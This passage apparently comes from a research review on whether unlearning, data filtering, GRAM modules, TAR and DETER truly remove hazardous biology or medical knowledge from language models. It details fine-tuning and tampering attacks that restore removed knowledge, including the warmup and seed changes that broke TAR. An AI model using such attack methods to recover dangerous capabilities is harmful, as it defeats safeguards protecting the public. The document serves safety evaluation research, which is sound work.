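A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had a language model write a question about each one that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract at hand. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered and unfiltered models did well, but the circuit-broken models often failed.

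The filtered model lacks the facts but can process a text about them, while the circuit-broken model has facts in its weights but cannot process the topic. A model made with both methods did badly with or without the abstract, but after fine-tuning no model resisted the version with the abstract.

The filtered model is ignorant in the informational sense, apart from what the filter missed, but it can still understand biology texts. Whether it is ignorant in the practical sense depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage for the model could read it themselves. That is true of a date or a name, but less true of a technical paper that the user can't follow, or of a model with a search tool that works out which of a hundred papers matters. If the model runs on its developer's servers, its ability to use text it is given can be useful, because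 the developer can give trusted users a database of the missing facts and withhold it from everyone else.

### Why an ignorant model relearns quickly

A model that has never read about a virus has still learned English, chemistry and cell biology, so a paper on the virus contains little that is entirely new to it. Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of such related knowledge in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's amino acid sequence. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the entries in the database.

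The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins. At every size, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining. For the largest model, this cost $47–79. If the removed entries were of average length, the unfiltered model was trained on about 15 billion tokens of them, so the filtered model needed less than a tenth as much. Measured against the original training, that would be savings of more than 90%, even though the filtered model had nothing to remember. The comparison is rough, partly because fine-tuning concentrates on one subject and slightly worsens performance on others, but it shows why relearning has to be compared with learning in a never-trained control, not with the original training time.

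The size of the gap also depends on how much of an ability came from the removed data. In the three smallest models, removing viral proteins from the training data did not significantly change how well they predicted the effects of mutations in viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124, and most of that loss came from one family, the retroviruses. In the other cases, the models could apparently learn much of what these predictions require from other proteins.

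The same study shows why tests of such derived knowledge should give the unfiltered model the same fine-tuning as the filtered one. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measured mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two fine-tuned models was still about 0.09, down from about 0.12. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate avoids this unequal comparison by putting the original model through the same retraining.

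Text that the filter misses is another source of fast relearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. They also deliberately corrupted their own filter's labels and found that, when the labels were nearly clean, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter markedly less effective.

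### Evo 2: abilities that came back or had never gone

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including humans) from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this exclusion holds in the 7-billion-parameter version.

In two cases they fine-tuned the model on a group of related viruses but held back one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the held-out species' sequences as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. When they held back a whole genus, the next larger group, the model improved much less. In one family its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but stayed above the level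 for harmless DNA, and in the other it hardly fell after 2,000 steps.

The quick return is poor evidence that Evo 2 already contained knowledge of these viruses. Species in the same genus have very similar sequences, so the training data nearly contained the test data. The split by genus is closer to the independent facts that Deeb and Roger require, and there the model behaved much as a model without that knowledge should.

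Other abilities seem never to have been missing. Evo 2's output probabilities barely correlated with the effects of mutations on viral proteins, averaging 0.034. But when Wei and colleagues fitted a simple linear predictor to the model's activations, using 5,600 labelled mutations, the correlation was 0.159, comparable to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained on viruses. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the correlation for Evo 2's outputs rose to 0.164, while the activations became hardly more informative. A tester who saw this pattern in an unlearned model would take it for hidden knowledge.

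A control experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests a more limited reading of their conclusion that harmful knowledge was already present in Evo 2's activations. They fitted the same kind of predictor to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better, so Llama's correlation must have been about 0.10. For predicting how deadly influenza strains are to mice, with only 37 labelled strains, Evo 2 reached 0.46 and Llama about 0.26. The predictor therefore learned a good deal from the labels alone. Evo 2 adds something, but that may be general knowledge of how genes work, which it could have learned from the genomes left in its training data.

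An unfiltered copy of Evo 2 would show how much the exclusion achieved. Maiwald and colleagues, discussing another fine-tuning experiment on Evo 2, note that nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filter. Wei and colleagues add that the correlations are modest and don't show that the model is a real-world threat.

### A sharper standard: filtering single tokens

When a document contains both harmless and dangerous text, a filter that works on whole documents either discards the harmless text or lets the dangerous sentences through. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages in which a classifier had marked the medical tokens. In one variant, loss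 masking, these tokens stay in the input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

At the largest size, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30-fold. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked everyday health questions, they confidently invented answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" instead of admitting ignorance. Even so, the model with token removal was easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered one, perhaps because it could tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

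For the relearning test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. They also applied RMU to an unfiltered model and gave it the same training. The last column shows the RMU model's savings against each possible control, calculated from their results for the largest models.

| Control | Fine-tuning tokens needed, as a multiple of the RMU model's | Savings of the RMU model |
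|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 33% |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 | 67% |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 | 92% |

The same RMU model seems to have kept either a little of its medical knowledge or nearly all of it, depending on which filtered model is the standard. Leaks probably explain part of the difference, since a document filter leaves medical sentences in otherwise non-medical pages. But token removal also deprives a model of practice with ordinary medical prose, so some of that model's slowness in fine-tuning may come from unfamiliar language rather than missing facts. The RMU model also started from a much higher loss than the filtered models, so these savings are, if anything, too low.

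Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up, though the share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the share of pretraining tokens rose with size instead. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Neither result supports a fixed rule for how fast an ignorant model of a given size should relearn.

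### A cheaper standard: removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, and every other set requires another training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get many models from a single run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), comes from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It adds a small group of neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is active and training always updates it, but updates the general weights only part of the time. Deleting the module is meant to remove the model's knowledge of virology. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one run with four modules gives 16 possible models.

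Roland and colleagues measure success by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.78 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 78% of its training. Their smallest experiment used children's stories on 48 topics, and they removed some of four chosen topics. They then fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic. MaxEnt is the unlearning method that Lee and colleagues used in their distillation experiments.

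| Method | Removed topics, before fine-tuning | Removed topics, after fine-tuning | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The filtered model reaches 0.78 on topics left out of its training data, because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. GRAM is almost indistinguishable from the filtered model before and after the attack, while the attack returns the unlearned model nearly to the level of full training.

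The pattern was similar in models with 800 million parameters and real texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM also stayed close to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and both fell further behind an ordinary model as size increased. Part of their growing resistance to relearning comes from the test's design, because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject while the pretraining data grew. Roland and colleagues also point out in a summary of the work that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

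GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. When only half the data was labelled, the filtered models trained on the unlabelled half as if it were general text, and their ratio on the removed subjects rose to 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. A filtered model may therefore be a worse standard of ignorance than a model trained on everything that then had a module removed, if the labels are poor enough.

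But GRAM doesn't prove that a model is ignorant, as never training it on the material would. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the general weights learned from about half of the batches of sensitive text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen while the model learns from such text. The weights that remain after the deletion have therefore trained on the material, and their ignorance must again be inferred from tests. So far these tests have measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or carry out tasks. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

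## When resistance to retraining is not ignorance

How fast a model relearns an answer depends both on what its weights hold and on how well training works on those weights. A model can therefore be slow to relearn an answer it still holds, or learn one it lacks almost at once. No agreed number of training steps separates "fast" from "slow", but there are examples of all four combinations of holding or lacking an answer and learning it fast or slowly.

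| | Recovery is fast | Recovery is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present | Most unlearned models that still work well, for instance after RMU | Models protected by TAR, under some training settings; an unfiltered model with rescaled weights |
| Knowledge absent | A constructed model that learns its task in one step | Models trained on filtered data |

If resistance proved ignorance, the top right cell would be empty. If fast recovery proved hidden knowledge, the bottom left cell would be empty.

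### Present and quickly recovered

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the biology in WMDP. They saved eight versions of the model per method and added one published model, for 65 in all. They then subjected each model to eleven attacks, of which five searched for prompts and six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, removing weights or disturbing its activations. No fine-tuning attack lasted more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples.

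That was enough to restore more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that had left the model working well. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step could hardly teach a model the answers to a quarter of a biology exam, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, including its own, K-FADE, withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. K-FADE resisted training on Wikipedia text best but failed against documents related to the forgotten subject, so a tester who used only Wikipedia text would have overrated it. Shone and Dunlap examined K-FADE models on cybersecurity and made most of the right answers rank first again without any training.

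### A model trained to resist training

The exception in Che and colleagues' comparison was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks on TAR raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then runs 750 rounds of simulated attacks. In each round it fine-tunes the current weights θ for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures a loss on the result. It works out which change to the attacked weights would reduce this loss, and applies that change to θ. Differentiating through all 64 steps would be exact, but it is often impractical. The full objective is

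$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where the λs are weightings and the retain loss protects the model's other abilities.

Tamirisa and colleagues first designed the loss *L*_TR to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, but the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They then changed *L*_TR to make the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible, and the simulated attacks failed throughout. This objective doesn't measure how much information the model retains, so a model can satisfy it either by losing the knowledge or by keeping it and disrupting training.

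TAR resisted 26 real attacks, most of them 500 steps long, far better than RMU did. Its accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% before the attacks to an average of 35.2% afterwards, while RMU's rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. However, TAR lowered accuracy on other MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods, and against some learning rates not used in the simulated attacks.

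The damage looked worse when Che and colleagues asked for long answers. On MT-Bench, which tests these, their best TAR model scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original. They combine forgetting and damage in one score:

$$\frac{\text{points lost on WMDP}-\text{points lost on general tests}}{\text{points that separate the original model from chance on WMDP}}$$

TAR lost 42 points on WMDP and 38 on their weighted mix of general tests, and the original model was 45 points above chance, so TAR's score is (42 − 38)/45, or 0.09. A perfect method would score 1, and the best one they tested reached 0.96. They therefore call TAR's robustness "unremarkable". A model that can barely write is hard to restore with a few steps of fine-tuning, whatever it knows.

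### TAR under other seeds and settings

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked the released TAR model. Using the developers' code, they ran three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range they found, but for each attack the highest of the five scores on WMDP biology exceeded 60%, close to the model's score of roughly 70% before unlearning. RepNoise, which had also failed to hide knowledge from RTT, was similarly vulnerable when they varied the seed.

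Qi and colleagues also found that some of the attacks had failed because training started unstably, not because the model lacked the knowledge. In the first few steps, the gradients on the TAR model were enormous and the loss on the training text rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting updates wrecked the model before it could learn anything. To test this, they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and then let it decline. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack almost always restored most of the lost accuracy.

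Two other results suggest that the knowledge was never removed. One attack restored most of the accuracy using only the retain set, which should contain none of the hazardous biology. Some of that gain may be new learning, because the attack ran for a thousand steps with 64 texts each, and no model that had never been trained on the hazardous biology was put through the same training for comparison. The other result involved no retraining. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% in the standard test, but it got more than 45% right when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its full answers. The newer TAR model no longer has this weakness, but it responds badly to harmless biology questions too.

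The TAR paper reported the average result over all its attacks. Qi and colleagues object that an attacker needs only one attack that works, and that 20 of the 28 attacks in the version they examined were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same text. That version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

TAR still makes knowledge harder to recover, as its developers intended. Most attacks of 16 steps fail against it, and a careless attack of 1,000 steps may fail as well. But a tester who inferred from these failures that the knowledge was gone would be wrong.

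### Slower than ignorance

A model can also resist retraining more than one that never learned the material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about a billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, usually at five times the normal learning rate. These steps make the model worse at predicting medical text throughout pretraining.

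For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. The RMU models are filtered models that also went through RMU.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
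| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The amounts are small, since even the 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of those used to pretrain the largest model. But the twentyfold ratio is hard to explain as ignorance, because a model can't know less about a fact than one that was never trained on it.

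Most of the extra fine-tuning that DETER models need seems to come from how their weights respond to training on medical text. Another possible explanation is that the filtered models are not quite ignorant, because document filters let some medical text through and DETER may undo what the model learns from it. But token filtering also removes much of this text, and token-filtered models needed at most 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as document-filtered ones. A worse starting point is not enough to explain the difference either. At the largest size, the RMU model was worse than the DETER model at medical questions before fine-tuning, but it caught up on PubMed after only 0.15 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the models differ in what medical knowledge they retain or in how they organise it.

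Another of their experiments shows that a model's performance before an attack may reveal little about its resistance. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared their averages in a 113-million-parameter model, the excess loss on PubMed before fine-tuning was 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. The model looked far more ignorant but needed almost exactly the same amount of fine-tuning.

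By the informational definition, there is less reason to call a DETER model ignorant than a filtered model, because the DETER model's weights depend on medical documents that the filtered model never saw. In the one-parameter model, a step of gradient ascent on a label *Y* would move the parameter from 0 to −0.5·*Y*. Its sign would then be the opposite of *Y*'s, which gives a full bit of information about the label. Yet the model would need four steps to relearn the label, compared with three for a model that never saw it.

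Rosati and colleagues observed something similar after unlearning. They taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news reports into four categories, then removed its ability to recognise two of them. Relearning those two took 252 steps on average, whereas the same pretrained model needed only 75 if it had never been taught to sort news. In Ebbinghaus's terms, the savings were −236%. The comparison is imperfect because the untaught model was also bad at the two categories that the unlearned model had kept, but it shows that unlearning can make a model slower to learn a task than it was before it was taught the task at all.

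*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) deliberately seeks this effect to prevent a model from acquiring a forbidden ability later. In one test, the protection had a modest advantage. After ordinary fine-tuning on economics and ten passes of an attack, the protected model scored 5.1% on the measure of the forbidden material, and the unprotected model scored 6.5%.

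### The same outputs at a different speed

Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at very different speeds. Rosati and colleagues demonstrate this with attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the others. Each attention head uses the weight matrix *W*_Q to compute a query from one token and *W*_K to compute a key from another, then multiplies the query by the key. Multiplying *W*_Q by a number α and dividing *W*_K by α leaves every such product unchanged, and therefore every output of the model. This change takes one pass through the weights and no training.

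The change does affect later training. In the two-weight model, which outputs *ab*, one training step with step size η moves the output towards a new target by about η(*a*² + *b*²) times the remaining distance. With η = 0.01, three versions of the same model behave quite differently.

| *a* | *b* | Output | Share of the distance covered by one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 64% |
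| 1/24 | 24 | 1 | 576%, far past the target |

Moderate rescaling makes this model learn 32 times as fast, but too much makes it overshoot. In a language model, training after rescaling is equivalent to training the original with different step sizes. Under plain gradient descent, rescaling divides the steps for the query weights by α² and multiplies the steps for the key weights by α². With α = 8, the keys move 64 times as far as usual and the queries 1/64 as far.

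Rescaling leaves the information in the weights unchanged, because anyone who knows α can reverse it. If two models hold the same information but relearn at different speeds, relearning speed cannot measure that information. In one scrubbed BERT-Tiny model, rescaling with α = 32 cut relearning from 280 steps to 25 without changing the model's outputs. The untaught model took 75 steps, so the savings rose from −273% to +67%. A fair comparison would also rescale the untaught model, which Rosati and colleagues did not do.

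A developer could use this to slow attackers down. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), an earlier paper led by Rosati, describes a method that inserts extra layers into a model and adjusts the weights around them so that the outputs stay the same. The loss then becomes so steep in some directions that gradient descent must take tiny steps to avoid overshooting. Such a model would resist fine-tuning on a subject even while it still answered questions about that subject.

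The order of training can also slow recovery. Rosati and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the same block of target text at different points in a longer run. The model generally took longer to recover the task when the block came earlier, even though every version had trained on the same material.

### No information, and recovery in one step

For the bottom left cell, Rosati and colleagues construct a model with a single weight. The input *X* is either +1 or −1, the right answer *Y* is always equal to *X*, and the model outputs *aX*. Its developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 whatever the input, and the output carries no information about the answer. Because *X*² = 1, the loss is

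$$\tfrac12(aX-X)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

Its gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model now gets everything right.

It would even appear to have hidden knowledge in a test on held-out questions. If the attacker trains it only on *X* = +1, it also answers correctly for *X* = −1, but the training taught it that answer because one rule covers both inputs. RTT guards against this by using independent facts, which no common rule connects. The problem mainly affects tests of skills and closely related facts, where only a never-trained control can show how much the training itself taught.

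In a variant with two weights and the output *abX*, two models can have the same outputs and the same lack of information but learn very differently. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step of gradient descent again reaches the perfect answer. With both weights at 0, the gradient is also zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

Rosati and colleagues also tried a more realistic version. They froze Pythia-160M and added a final news classifier, with one matrix set to zero so that it gave the same output for every text. Training only this matrix usually brought accuracy to 70% after a single step. When they shrank its inputs to 2% of their size, the same training took about 306 steps, and at 1.5% accuracy did not reach 70% within 500 steps. Raising the learning rate to match would cancel the difference exactly. This model is less ignorant than the one with a single weight, however, because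 the frozen layers had already learned from ordinary text to represent what a news report is about, and the model lacked only the connection from that representation to the answer.

Because of these examples, a developer can't promise that every model with zero information about a subject will withstand, say, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Rescaling doesn't change the information, so the promise would have to hold for the fastest-learning version that rescaling can produce. It would also have to hold for the one-weight model, which needs only one step. Zero information alone therefore guarantees nothing beyond that one step. Rosati and colleagues stress that this limits what anyone can certify but does not make filtering or unlearning useless.

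### The Deep Ignorance models again

They make a bolder claim about the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, whose resistance to retraining they call "simply artifacts of the parameterization" in their introduction. They mean that it comes from the scale at which the developers happened to store the weights. To test this, they fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from WMDP biology, and held back 100 others. Each run used plain gradient descent at one learning rate for 293 steps, with four questions per step. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

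| Model | α | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage. It also made the unfiltered model the slowest of the four, although that model's outputs before the attack were unchanged and its weights still held everything it had learned. Its knowledge was clearly present but slow to respond to training. The ranking of two models in a relearning test can therefore depend on the arbitrary scale of their weights.

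Rescaling reduced the gap between the two models on the held-out questions from 14.7 points to 6.0, so filtering may still have had some effect. The remaining gap is uncertain, because with only 100 questions each score has a sampling margin of about 10 points. The three seeds don't reduce this uncertainty, because they changed only the order of the training questions.

The held-out scores may reflect little knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology, so a model could reach the filtered model's 45.3% without knowing any biology. Training on questions about other facts can teach a model this kind of trick, and perhaps a few overlapping answers, but not the biology that the filter removed. Rescaling may simply have helped the filtered model learn these tricks and answers faster.

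The comparison is also lopsided because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but did not try to speed up the unfiltered one. By their own argument, a fair ranking compares both models at the fastest scale an attacker can easily reach. An unfiltered model with α = 8 might well have been faster again. The slowed unfiltered model might only need a lower learning rate. It may have been overshooting, like the toy model with *b* = 24, since α = 1/24 makes the effective steps for the query weights 576 times as large.

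Plain gradient descent makes rescaling look more powerful than it would be in many attacks. Adam, an optimiser more common for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients. For α = 8, the same derivation then gives a factor of 8 instead of 64, so rescaling should still matter, but less.

Above all, the attack was far smaller than the original one, which lasted about 10,000 steps and used biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, and the new experiment included no model with such safeguards. It also doesn't affect their clearest result, that training on Wikipedia text revived biology knowledge in the circuit-broken models but not in the filtered ones, because rescaling can't make Wikipedia text restore facts that the weights don't hold. Later in their paper, Rosati and colleagues restrict their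 conclusion to "these runs and budget", and the evidence supports nothing broader. O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly.

### What a better test would add

The argument from resistance to ignorance fails at different points in these cases, and each failure calls for a different check.

| Case | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | The tester's fine-tuning was not suitable | Several seeds, a slow start to training, a wide range of learning rates |
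| Rescaled unfiltered model | The tester's fine-tuning was not suitable for weights at this scale | Rescaling the weights before training |
| DETER | Greater resistance does not mean greater ignorance | A filtered model under the same attack |
| One-weight model | The fine-tuning taught the answer | Independent facts, or a never-trained control |

None of them refutes the premise that some suitable fine-tuning would bring out hidden knowledge. Refuting it would still require a case such as a fact stored in encrypted form.

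The simplest addition would be to report the loss on the attacker's own training text. If that loss never fell, as in the failed attacks on TAR, the model learned nothing from the training, and its low score on the forgotten subject is no evidence about what it knows. Testers should also repeat each attack and report the best result. An attack that works in 40% of runs has a 60% chance of failing once, but only an 8% chance of failing five times in a row.

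Testing a model with more attacks helps only if the attacks differ from one another. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked on 65 models, so the eleven results provide much less evidence than eleven independent results would. Fine-tuning was usually the strongest attack. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, but it matched or beat secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on only 60. A tester who relies on fine-tuning alone will therefore occasionally miss knowledge that a prompt would reveal.

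*TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tampering attacks, defences and tests of general ability, which should make results easier to compare. But developers can tune their defences to a fixed set, as TAR was tuned to its simulated attacks. Qi and colleagues broke TAR by examining how it worked and designing an attack specifically for it.

Invented facts, one of the easier substitutes for a never-trained control, also help to distinguish a model that learns everything slowly from one that lacks the knowledge. If the model learns them as slowly as the forgotten facts, the resistance comes from how it trains in general. If it learns them at a normal speed, the resistance is specific to the subject, but that doesn't establish ignorance, because a method like DETER might produce the same pattern. More fine-tuning won't settle the question then, so the tester has to look for the answers in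 the activations or check the record of what the model was trained on.
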